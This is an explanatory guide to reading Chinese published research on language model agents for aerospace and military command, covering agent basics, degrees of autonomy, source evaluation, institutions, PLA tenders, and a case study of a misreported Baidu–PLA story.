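# Language Model Agents in Chinese Aerospace and Defence: How to Read and Judge the Published Research

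## What a language model agent is and why aerospace and defence are hard places to use one

A language model agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools or other software, reads the results and continues towards a goal. Businesses use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. Chinese military universities, state aerospace groups and civilian laboratories publish research on agents for aircraft, drones, spacecraft and command posts. A command agent does staff work for a military commander, such as summarising reports or drafting plans. The papers use terms from both machine learning and military command, and a reader needs to know some of each to tell what a system does.

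### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model, a general model such as Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek that others can specialise. A base model writes fluently even when it is wrong. A fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources is called a hallucination, and at the end of 2025 no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

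A language model on its own only returns text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a model running in a loop of planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. Ordinary software around the model, which they call the harness, turns its text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as new text. Other software gives the model its tools and memory.

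Suppose an operator gives an agent the goal of explaining an alarm from a satellite's power system and drafting an anomaly report. The model plans to check the power readings first, so it writes a tool call to query the telemetry database. The harness runs the query and returns readings of 0.24 volts and no current from the solar panels, so the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and running on batteries. The model therefore requests the battery currents next. Packs 3 and 4 are supplying 0.34 and 0.35 amperes, while pack 2 supplies nothing and its temperature is steady. The model then searches the maintenance files for similar cases, drafts a report that names an open circuit in pack 2, and stops.

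The readings come from a worked example in *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* by Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026). Their system, SpaceHMchat, is an open-source assistant from Xi'an Jiaotong University for engineers who look after spacecraft power systems. The job is routine everywhere. For example, operators of NASA's Deep Space Network file a discrepancy report each time they find an anomalous reading, and *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) proposes training a language model on those reports to suggest causes and responses.

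An agent needs a way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the loop as running until the task is complete or the agent reaches a set limit, and shows that without an effective limit it can keep calling models and tools indefinitely. An agent must also revise its behaviour as its observations change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses this requirement to distinguish agents from single model calls, static retrieval systems and fixed scripts. In the satellite example, the test is whether a normal reading from pack 2 would have led to a different next step. SpaceHMchat is a borderline case because its model chooses and calls tools, but a person's messages move it from one stage of the work to the next.

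### Fine-tuning, retrieval and distillation

Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller set of specialised examples. Di and colleagues turned recordings from power-system sensors into questions and answers and used them to fine-tune a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The fine-tuned model identified the right fault in 89.43% of more than 85,000 test samples. The same model did poorly without this training.

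Retrieval searches a store of documents for the passages closest to the question and gives them to the model so it can base its answer on them, without changing the model's weights. Staff can update such a system by adding a document. SpaceHMchat uses retrieval for maintenance advice. In 50 trial tasks, 939 of its 965 citations led to a document that Di and colleagues could open. They attribute the other 26 to references lost while the model was writing, and report that the content was in the store.

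Builders disagree about whether fine-tuning or retrieval suits spacecraft better. *PHOENIX* (2026), a design for extending the life of satellites, relies on fine-tuning for its team of ground agents because retrieval from a database added little accuracy on telemetry in an earlier benchmark. That result is compatible with the Xi'an design, which uses fine-tuning for patterns in sensor data and retrieval for manuals and case reports.

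Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation is attractive in aerospace because the student may fit on a computer that is too small for the teacher. But because the student learns by imitation, it can pick up the teacher's errors as well as its skills.

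### Three degrees of authority

How much an error matters depends on what the software is allowed to do on its own. Most of the systems in the literature have one of three degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | What the software does | Satellite example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | Produces reports, options or drafts. A person takes every step that has an effect outside the software. | Drafts the anomaly report; an engineer decides what to do about the battery. |
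| Acts under supervision | Carries out actions while a person approves each one, or watches and can stop it in time. | Prepares a command to switch batteries and sends it once an engineer approves. |
| Acts alone | Carries out actions that no person is in a position to approve or stop beforehand. | Finds the fault while out of radio contact and switches batteries itself. |

Di and colleagues built SpaceHMchat to advise, and they call it a copilot. They rule out a fully autonomous agent because spacecraft health management involves "absolute human control authority". They also sketch a future version, which they have not built, that would send repair commands directly. For that version, they assume that models will come to exceed human ability and that someone will settle who is responsible for mistakes.

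*PHOENIX* shows why readers should check who or what gives "approval". A command reaches the satellite only after a Safety Agent validates it and a Supervisor approves it, but both are fine-tuned copies of the same small Llama model. Having one model check another may catch errors, but it puts no person in charge, so on that evidence alone the design does not qualify as acting under supervision.

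Military writers often ask instead whether a commander is in the loop (approving each action), on the loop (watching with the power to intervene) or out of the loop (doing neither). Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, a study of Chinese command systems for a Dutch think tank, finds that the Chinese debate has been relatively pragmatic. Participants have looked for arrangements that bring an operational advantage and have not treated traditional human control as an absolute requirement, though senior officers have also stressed combining human and machine intelligence. Acting under supervision covers both "in" and "on", so it helps to note which one a paper means.

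An agent that only advises can still steer a decision, even without formal authority. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that an agent which chooses its own sources partly determines what the commander will know. They add that having an operator present does not establish oversight, because opaque, fast-moving systems leave the operator less time and a poorer understanding of what is going on.

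### The observe, orient, decide, act loop

Many Chinese papers on command agents use a model of decision-making from the American air force, the OODA loop, as a yardstick. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Colonel John Boyd developed it to explain success in air combat during the Korean War. A fighter pilot observes, orients (interprets what he sees using experience and context), decides, acts, and then observes again. A pilot who completes this loop faster than the opponent gains an advantage. The idea was looser than its later fame suggests. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s but didn't need a sketch of the loop until his last briefing, in the early 1990s.

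Decision support is software that informs or proposes a decision which a person then makes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places the software's main contribution in the observing and orienting steps of the loop, where it assembles a coherent picture from scattered data, and then in the deciding step, where it generates and ranks options. People still carry out the action. Kania cites work of this kind from a research institute of CETC, a state electronics group, and from a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

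Boyd's loop is easy to borrow because it resembles the agent loop, but readers should be a little wary of the comparison because Boyd was describing people in a contest, not a software mechanism. Richard and colleagues note that his loop follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who has authority to do what, how headquarters at different levels interact, and how information moves between them. Labelling a module "orient" also doesn't show that it does that job. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame test for language models, divides its agent into modules that follow the loop, but the experiments covered only preliminary strategy generation because the researchers had not finished joining the modules together. Time saved per cycle is an obvious thing to measure, but it is not evidence that the decisions were good.

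### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

The interest in Boyd's loop is part of a larger programme. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes three stages in the PLA's modernisation. Mechanization brought in advanced machinery, informatization brought in networks and data, and intelligentization brings in AI and other emerging technologies. The report finds that the PLA is experimenting with AI to speed up and improve its decision loop.

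Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision support software partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Since 2015 Chinese military leaders have spoken of "five incapables", the charge that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Kania thinks real progress has followed, though the PLA's own commentaries still describe the problem as not fully resolved. This makes the quality of human supervision harder to judge, because the officers who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes may be the ones it is meant to help.

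Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian industry and universities into defence work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and under Xi Jinping it aims to integrate the two sectors and let civilian firms compete for military contracts. Beijing now uses the term less in public, but its goals are much the same. The Georgetown centre that published that study also reports, in ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, that the PLA is actively adopting commercially available language models.

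Readers can conclude little from a civilian address on a paper. The SpaceHMchat paper has eight authors, one of whom lists a laboratory at the Rocket Force University of Engineering, a PLA institution. This shows a connection between the civilian university and the military one, but not that the PLA uses the software.

### Why errors cost more here

Agents have done best at writing software because, as Reid and colleagues explain, a program can check the output and mistakes show up quickly. They do worse at long-range planning, where there is nothing to check a plan against and early errors carry forward into every later step. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a chain of 50 steps is entirely right only about 60% of the time. Real agents can do better than this because they can notice a bad result and recover, but they can also do worse because each output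 becomes the next input, so one early misreading can spoil everything after it.

Aerospace adds the problem of rare conditions. Spacecraft telemetry is noisy, irregular and highly imbalanced, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), and missing a critical anomaly can mean losing the spacecraft. In one worked run, SpaceHMchat's detector flagged about 0.15% of the data. If that were the true share of anomalies, a program that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99.8% of the time but miss every anomaly. Readers therefore learn very little from overall accuracy unless the paper also gives the share of real faults caught and the number of false alarms.

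Time is also short. SpaceHMchat needs about 49 seconds to identify a fault and a little over two minutes for each search of its documents. That is fast enough to help a ground team that would otherwise spend more than half an hour reading, but it would be far too slow for an aircraft in trouble. Engineers can reach many satellites only during passes over a ground station, so a fault between passes has to wait unless the spacecraft can deal with it alone.

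A spacecraft that has to handle a fault alone is limited by its onboard computing. Di and colleagues recommend a base model of at least 14 billion weights for finding faults. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size needs 28 gigabytes for its weights alone, more than most flight computers can hold. Smaller neural networks can run in orbit, but engineers may not be able to see why one of them raised an alarm. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) makes explanation a basic requirement for trusting an algorithm in orbit.

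Secrecy is another difficulty. Di and colleagues say aerospace data is scarce because of strict confidentiality, so they built a replica of a satellite power system, injected 17 types of fault into it and published the recordings, which is more than most teams offer. But outsiders without flight data cannot check whether satellites in orbit fail the way the replica does.

Unlike a broken battery, an enemy tries to mislead the agent. Richard and colleagues list manipulation by an adversary, incomplete information and immediate consequences among the things that make command a demanding setting for agents. If an agent observes false information, that information will shape its plan and its later actions. The PLA has reason to take this seriously, because it has spent decades developing ways to attack other countries' command networks. Kania notes that the PLA's own wargaming experts recognise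 how much more complex and uncertain a real battlefield is than a game.

### Assurance and certification

Assurance means planning and producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Richard and colleagues divide it into a claim about what must be true, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For SpaceHMchat, a claim might be that it correctly identifies nine in ten common power faults on one type of satellite. The evidence would be its results on the 85,000 test samples, where it scored just under nine in ten. The argument would have to show that faults injected into a replica resemble faults in orbit.

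Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and concluded that test results are weak support for claims about how an agent will behave in use. An agent that keeps a memory between sessions is no longer quite the system the testers examined, and one that gains new tools after testing can do things nobody tested. They think narrower claims can still hold up, such as claims about a tightly bounded mission, but they base this mainly on reasoning about how agents work and have not run their own trials.

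Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules. Putting a military system into service is a separate decision. Whoever makes it, usually someone outside the test organisation, weighs the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. Di and colleagues describe SpaceHMchat as a "forward-looking exploratory study", so it is well short of either step.

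## How to find the published record and allow for what it leaves out

Di and colleagues published the SpaceHMchat paper in English and put their data online with it. Most Chinese work on military agents is harder to find, and readers have to piece it together from Chinese-language journals, patent databases, purchasing notices and newspapers. Each of these sources is good evidence for some claims and poor for others.

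### What each kind of source can support

| Claim | Best evidence | Next best | Weak on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How a system works and how it did in tests | Journal paper or arXiv preprint with data and code | Paper without data, then a patent | News report, vendor's page |
| What the PLA wants to buy | The tender itself | Foreign study of many tenders | Military press |
| What officers and military scholars think about AI | Military press, papers by PLA authors | Foreign analysis that quotes them | Patent, tender |

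Journals send papers to other specialists for review before accepting them, which gives some protection against errors, though standards vary a lot. arXiv is a public server where authors post papers, called preprints, without peer review, often months before a journal version appears. A preprint with code and data can be better evidence than a reviewed paper without them, because a reader can rerun the tests.

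A patent application describes an invention in detail and has a filing date, but it is weak evidence that the invention performs well. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the American security company Recorded Future, treats a run of filings by PLA institutes as a sign that the PLA is serious about testing generative AI, which is a fair inference about intent. One application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology has OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the inventors had used any OpenAI tool. The study also gives two dates for a filing by a state weapons institute, December 2024 in the summary and October in the body. Readers can quickly check the date in the patent record.

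A tender is the best evidence of what a PLA body wanted on a given date, but it doesn't show that anyone delivered what was wanted. The military press is a useful source of arguments. In August 2024, for example, *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, ran an article arguing that large models can draft intelligence briefs but cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. Haver cautions that such articles do not necessarily represent PLA policy.

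Foreign analysts save readers much translation, but their footnotes are worth checking. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Cheung (2026) cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware to support a claim about removing watermarks. The note before it cites a paper with a title about watermarks, but for a different claim. Three of the notes seem to have changed places. The papers may well support the claims, but a reader who copied the references would cite the wrong ones.

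### The main journals

*Command Control & Simulation*, a journal run by the 716 Research Institute of China's state shipbuilding group, is a good place to start looking for papers on command agents. A catalogue page from the journal dealer Oriprobe, *Command Control & Simulation*, lists fire control, command systems, simulation and foreign military technology among the journal's subjects. The journal is free to read, according to its DOAJ directory entry, *Zhihui kongzhi yu fangzhen* (2023).

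*Systems Engineering and Electronics* covers electronics, signal processing, reliability, communications, and guidance, navigation and control. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) describes the journal's field as aerospace engineering and defence technology. Four of the eight guest editors for one special column in that call are from the National University of Defense Technology. The sponsors of the English-language sister journal, *Journal of Systems Engineering and Electronics*, include the Defense Technology Academy of CASIC, a state missile and space group.

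*Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* is the obvious journal to search for work on aircraft, drones and spacecraft. It has appeared since 1965 and now comes out twice a month. SciOpen lists the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Beihang University as the journal's sponsors, and aerospace researchers, teachers and graduate students as its main readers.

*Acta Automatica Sinica*, from the Chinese Association of Automation and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, publishes work on control, robotics and machine learning, and is more useful for methods than for military systems. *Defence Technology*, a journal of the China Ordnance Society, publishes weapons and defence engineering research in English. Papers on wargame agents also appear in the *Journal of System Simulation*, an open-access journal that takes mostly Chinese manuscripts.

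### Secrecy, delay and exaggeration

Authors can publish only what their employers clear. Under the submission rules (*投稿须知*) of *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, the secrecy office of the first author's institution must certify that a paper contains no state or internal secrets. The 2026 call for papers repeats the requirement. The English-language *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics* also requires authors with Chinese affiliations to complete a confidentiality form, according to a copy of its author guide on Wanwei Xueshu.

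The most sensitive work is the least likely to pass review, so finding no papers on some military use of agents is only weak evidence that nobody is working on it. A vague description of test data may also be due to the review rather than carelessness, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

Publication is also slow. Cheung estimates, without giving data, that work takes one to two years to appear in Chinese academic and military journals. Many journals print the date they received a manuscript, so readers can check individual papers. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a command-and-control model called C2-LLM, reached its journal on 20 November 2024 and appeared online on 25 March 2026, 16 months later. *基于大模型的联动处置多智能代理协同框架* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a design for a team of cooperating agents, went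 from submission to publication in under three months. Neither interval includes the time spent on the work before submission.

Because of the delay, Cheung treats the published experiments as the minimum of current Chinese capability. That holds only if the published results are sound, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. Haver points out that organisations which develop or sell these tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work and to play down their faults. So a paper can exaggerate its own system's performance while still understating what China can do now. Readers should allow for each error separately rather than assume that the two cancel out.

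### "Large model" does not always mean language model

Chinese authors often write 大模型, "large model", where an English author would name a particular type. The exact term for a large language model is 大语言模型. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) translates 大模型 as "foundation model" and uses it for both language models and multimodal models, which handle images and other inputs as well as text. Some authors extend the term to models that learn from sequences of battlefield positions instead of sentences.

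Haver sensibly counts a "large model" as generative AI only when something else in the document confirms it. The usual word for agent, 智能体, is also ambiguous because it covers game-playing programs that contain no language model. A search should combine 智能体 with 大语言模型 as well as 大模型, and the reader then has to check what system the researchers ran. Wu and colleagues use another term for agent, 智能代理, so one search will not find everything.

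### How CSET assembled its collection of tenders

Few outsiders will read PLA tenders in bulk, so much of what they know about them comes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco and colleagues at CSET studied more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Almost all were procurement announcements, notices of intent to buy, requests for quotations or open tenders.

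The researchers started with a larger set of purchasing documents. They used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with standard instructions to pick out the AI-related ones. The same model translated each tender into English and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked part of this output by hand. They then read a large subset of the tenders themselves, and returned to the Chinese text when analysing those on command, intelligence and targeting.

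Probasco and colleagues define "AI-related" broadly, including hardware that could run AI, data collection and labelling, autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. Their total is therefore not a count of requests for language models. They do not break it down by technique or military task, because some tenders give too little detail and others cover several techniques or tasks. Their description of where requests cluster is useful, but it doesn't show how much more common one kind of request was than another.

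The collection also contains only unclassified documents. The PLA published them largely to reach companies that had not worked for it before, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA may order quite different things from its established suppliers or in secret.

Checking is the hardest part of using these tenders, because they are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues leave out citations to individual documents due to their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. A quotation from one of the tenders is therefore a credible report by specialists who read it, and anyone who repeats it should attribute it to them. A reader who finds a live tender should save a copy that day. The researchers also do not know whether any of the requests led to a system in use.

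### A worked example: Baidu and the PLA laboratory

On Friday 12 January 2024, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported in *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* that a PLA laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its own AI system and two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark. Baidu replied the next day that it had no partnership with the institution, and that any researchers using its model would have used the public version.

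On Monday Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell 11.5%, their biggest drop since 2022, taking about HK$36 billion off the company's value. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that investors worried Washington might impose sanctions. The shares regained some of the loss on Tuesday after analysts called the selling excessive.

By then the newspaper had removed the key phrase, "physical link", a change that TechNode's *Baidu denies report of partnership with Chinese military organizations* (2024) confirms. The new wording was that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the two chatbots. According to Pekingnology's newsletter article *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, the newspaper did not flag the change until after Monday's trading.

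The news story named the scientist Sun Yifeng, his university and the journal, which is enough to find the paper. It is *Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2024), published in *Command Control & Simulation*. All four authors worked at the Information Engineering University of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, so the paper does have a military connection. A second catalogue record of the paper dates the issue to 1 April 2024 and links to a free PDF. The newspaper gave the date as December 2023, probably when an early version appeared online.

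The abstract already weakens the story. Sun and colleagues propose a framework for an agent that would interpret a battlefield, and discuss how language, multimodal and sequence models might serve as its memory. They don't mention any connection to Baidu in the abstract. In their conclusion, which Pekingnology reproduces in Chinese, they call the work a preliminary idea and attempt.

The researchers used three prompts. They gave Ernie a description of American and Libyan forces and asked what the Americans would do, then asked how Libya should respond. They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked what movements would come next. They judged Ernie's answers too general and Spark's more specific, but they set no scoring criteria and printed only part of the first prompt. Pekingnology adds that the models' training data could have included these historical battles, in which case a correct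 answer would show recall rather than prediction. The newspaper placed the Libyan scenario in 2011, but the aircraft and targets in the prompt are those of 1986.

The news story claimed that the process was "completely free of human involvement". This seems to come from a sentence by Sun's team, quoted by Pekingnology, that uses the word 全自动, "fully automatic". Pekingnology argues that the word here means something closer to "of its own volition", but that reading is strained. A simpler explanation is that the sentence defines what the team wants such a system to do, and doesn't describe the tests, for which people chose the battles and wrote the questions.

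Pekingnology is a polemic and needs checking too. It once translates the researchers' "LLM" as "Long Short-Term Memory", an older and different kind of neural network. But it prints enough of the Chinese for a reader to catch the mistake, and its main finding agrees with the abstract and with Baidu's account. Baidu said the researchers had written prompts and received responses from a model open to the public (Xu, 2024, *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*). These sources support only one part of the story, that PLA researchers tried out two commercial chatbots.

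### Tracing a news claim to its paper

Claims tend to grow as outlets copy one another. iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* repeated the point about human involvement from a website that had taken it from the newspaper. Claims about ChatBIT, a military question-answering model, also grew. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, by scoring how closely their answers overlapped with reference answers. Pakistan Today carried a report that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* reported that ChatBIT itself had reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance.

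To check a claim of this kind:

1. Note the researchers, institution, journal and date in the news report. If it gives none, follow its links back to the outlet that read the paper.
2. Search in Chinese characters for the authors and the title. English names are unreliable: BGR turned the journal in the Baidu case into "Common Control & Simulation".
3. Read the abstract for its main verb. 提出 (propose) and 设计 (design) do not mean that anyone built the system.
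4. Open the full text and find the test. Look for who supplied the inputs, how many trials there were and what the authors compared the results with.
5. Write down the date the journal received the paper and the exact model the authors used.
6. Set each sentence of the news report beside the passage it came from. Look for an archived earlier version of the report and for replies from any company it names.
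7. If the paper doesn't turn up, attribute the claim to the news outlet and treat it as unconfirmed.

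## How to identify the institutions and what they want

The first page of a Chinese paper usually shows who wrote it and often who paid for it. It rarely explains what the writers' employer does or who controls that organisation, because Chinese readers mostly know that already.

### Reading an author line

Small letters or numbers link each author to one or more employers. An asterisk usually marks the corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper and is often the senior member of the team. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that turns a commander's intent into an operational plan and then tests the plan against a simulated opponent. Its eight authors list four affiliations: a computing school at Zhengzhou University, a Ministry of Education centre for "intelligent swarm systems", a national supercomputing centre and a provincial centre for large-model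 technology. None of these is a military institution, although the subject is clearly military, and the affiliations don't show whether the PLA asked for the work.

Many Chinese journals also print a library code, labelled 中图分类号, near the abstract. Codes beginning with E cover military science, TJ weapons, V aviation and spaceflight, and TP automation and computing. For example, a 2026 review of software that recommends operational plans, by Jiao, Luo and colleagues in *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, has the codes E919 and TJ01. All four authors work at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which is consistent with those codes. Their postcode, 410073, also helps identify the university because it stays the same when English versions of the name vary.

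Papers from institutes of the state groups often leave the parent company out of the affiliation. *数智背景下美军情报、监视、侦察(ISR)系统发展研究及启示* (Liu, 2026), a study of American military surveillance systems, lists only 中国西南电子技术研究所, the Southwest China Institute of Electronic Technology in Chengdu. That is another name for the 10th Research Institute of CETC, the state electronics group. An institute's website or recruitment notices usually name the parent.

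### Funding notes and unit numbers

The funding note, 基金项目, is normally at the foot of the first page. A few phrases come up again and again:

| Phrase | Meaning | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 国家自然科学基金 | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Very little. Civilian and military researchers both win these grants. |
| 航空科学基金 | Aeronautical Science Foundation | Aviation research, military or civil |
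| 国防基础科研 | Defence basic research programme | A defence purpose, possibly a distant one |
| 装备预研 | Equipment pre-research | Early work towards military equipment |

Searching for a paper's grant number may turn up other papers under the same grant that describe the project more openly. The lack of a funding note is weak evidence that the work is civilian, because authors may have had to leave out a sensitive grant.

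Some authors give a military unit number instead of an institution, such as "中国人民解放军61398部队" (Unit 61398 of the PLA). The five digits are a cover designation and don't describe the unit's job. To identify the unit, a reader can compare the city, postcode and co-authors with those on other papers, though a match only suggests an identity and doesn't prove it. Reorganisations have changed many of the numbers, so an identification from 2012 may be wrong for a paper from 2026.

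Purchasing records sometimes don't identify the buyer. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA*, a concealed buyer is generally a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. It could be a PLA unit, but it isn't necessarily one.

### PLA universities and academies

The English names of the military institutions are easy to confuse, so it helps to know the Chinese ones.

| Chinese name | English name | Main job |
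| --- | --- | --- |
| 国防科技大学 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) | Science and engineering for the whole PLA |
| 国防大学 | National Defense University | Training the most senior commanders |
| 军事科学院 | Academy of Military Sciences | Doctrine and military research |
| 陆军工程大学 | Army Engineering University | Communications and land-force command |
| 空军工程大学 | Air Force Engineering University | Aviation and air defence engineering |
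| 信息支援部队工程大学 | Information Support Force Engineering University | Networks and information systems |
| 武警工程大学 | Engineering University of the People's Armed Police | Engineering for the paramilitary police |

NUDT publishes the most useful technical work for a reader interested in command agents. The review by Jiao and colleagues is typical in covering older mathematical methods alongside AI ones. It surveys other people's research, so it isn't evidence that NUDT has a working system.

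The National Defense University writes more about command itself. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of its College of Joint Operations, wrote a *PLA Daily* article on how artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, might change war. The LessWrong post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* identifies Hu as a former major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Hu's background makes the article more interesting than an ordinary opinion piece, though it is still opinion. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, the same college built a "virtual commander" to lead simulated campaigns and keeps it inside a laboratory in Shijiazhuang.

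The Academy of Military Sciences is a better guide to doctrine than to software. For example, Kania cites "First-class militaries design wars", a 2016 *PLA Daily* article by the academy's Jia Daojin, for the recurring idea in Chinese commentary that the PLA should shape the next kind of warfare by choosing what to develop now.

Institutions also change their names and owners. The Strategic Support Force, which appears in the author line of the Baidu paper by Sun's team, ceased to exist in April 2024, the month the paper came out. Kania reports that its main parts became three forces directly under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In May 2025, IDSA's *China Military Digest* (2025) reported in a headline that China would establish three new military academies, one of which is the Information Support Force university. A Chinese headline in a digest from XUST,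 a university in Xi'an, uses the phrase 调整组建 ("adjust and form"), which suggests that the commission built the academies from existing schools. Older papers by the same researchers will therefore list different institution names.

The People's Armed Police is a separate force from the PLA, so its papers are weak evidence of what the PLA is doing. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police engineering university developed "Aiwu LLM+", which Defense One (2025) describes as combining language models, analysis of several kinds of data and a virtual assistant to plan tasks within command information systems. That is close to the definition of a command agent, but the description is too general to show whether the software chooses its own next step.

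### Defence universities and civilian researchers

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are civilian universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry: Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Their published research ranges from engines to drone control, and much of it has no particular military purpose.

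*Aeronautical and Astronautical Engineering in China* by Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose first author is a Beihang professor, is a good overview. It reviews aircraft, rockets and satellites at length but gives generative models a single sentence, proposing them for decision support, route planning, predictive maintenance and supply chains. Someone who read only papers about agents would overestimate how much agents matter to Chinese aerospace engineers.

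Universities outside the seven also do openly military work. For example, a Tsinghua University faculty page lists *Command-agent* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "reconstructing warfare simulation and command decision-making" with language models. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, has over a hundred institutes, so the institute's name is more informative than the academy's. Its Institute of Automation is the most relevant to research on agents and produced the wargame test *WGSR-Bench*.

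Civil aviation bodies mostly publish rules, certificates and standards. The Civil Aviation Administration of China certifies aircraft, including the C919 airliner in 2022. Xiang and colleagues highlight a Chinese proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, *研究制定电驱动航空器适航要求*, on airworthiness rules for electric aircraft. An official safety requirement for language models would appear in a document of this kind, although this proposal is not about them.

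### State groups and companies

Six state groups build most of China's military equipment. Their research is scattered among hundreds of institutes, many of them with numbers for names.

| Group | Chinese name | Main business | A place to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVIC | 中国航空工业集团 | Aircraft | *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* |
| CASC | 中国航天科技集团 | Rockets and spacecraft | The same journal, under the names of its academies |
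| CASIC | 中国航天科工集团 | Missiles and some space systems | *Journal of Systems Engineering and Electronics*, which its Defense Technology Academy co-sponsors |
| CETC | 中国电子科技集团 | Radar, communications, command systems | Liu's study of American surveillance systems |
| CSSC | 中国船舶集团 | Ships and naval electronics | *Command Control & Simulation*, from its 716 Research Institute |
| Norinco | 中国兵器工业集团 | Land weapons | *Defence Technology* |

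Contract awards show which of these groups sell AI to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. CETC, CASC and Norinco won the most contracts among state companies, and 11 of the top 15 winners were state companies or research institutions tied to defence. The Seven Sons and affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also near the top.

There are also many newer suppliers. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues relied on the companies' own disclosures and think many have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so "private" is too strong a word for the whole group.

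Commercial model makers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu publish model weights or technical reports, for example the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which help readers find out what a military system was built from. A company that releases its weights may not know who is using them.

### What the tenders ask for

The priorities in the tenders Probasco and colleagues studied go beyond language models. For decision support, PLA buyers wanted software to follow world events on a map, predict how they would develop and help commanders plan a response. One tender was for large models that could work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Another was for a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

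Data fusion means combining information from different sources into one picture. Some buyers only wanted AI to clean up a weak signal from one sensor. More ambitious buyers wanted to locate an object using several sensors, or to track many moving objects by combining data from cameras, thermal imagers and satellites. An agent could use such a system, but other kinds of software do most of the processing.

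Requests about the sea were especially common, covering weather, tides, shipping patterns, underwater noise and how to recognise objects by sonar. Much of this would be just as useful to an oceanographer, and Probasco and colleagues say it is difficult or impossible to tell research, safety and military uses apart. They assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable for the collection as a whole but could be wrong for any one tender.

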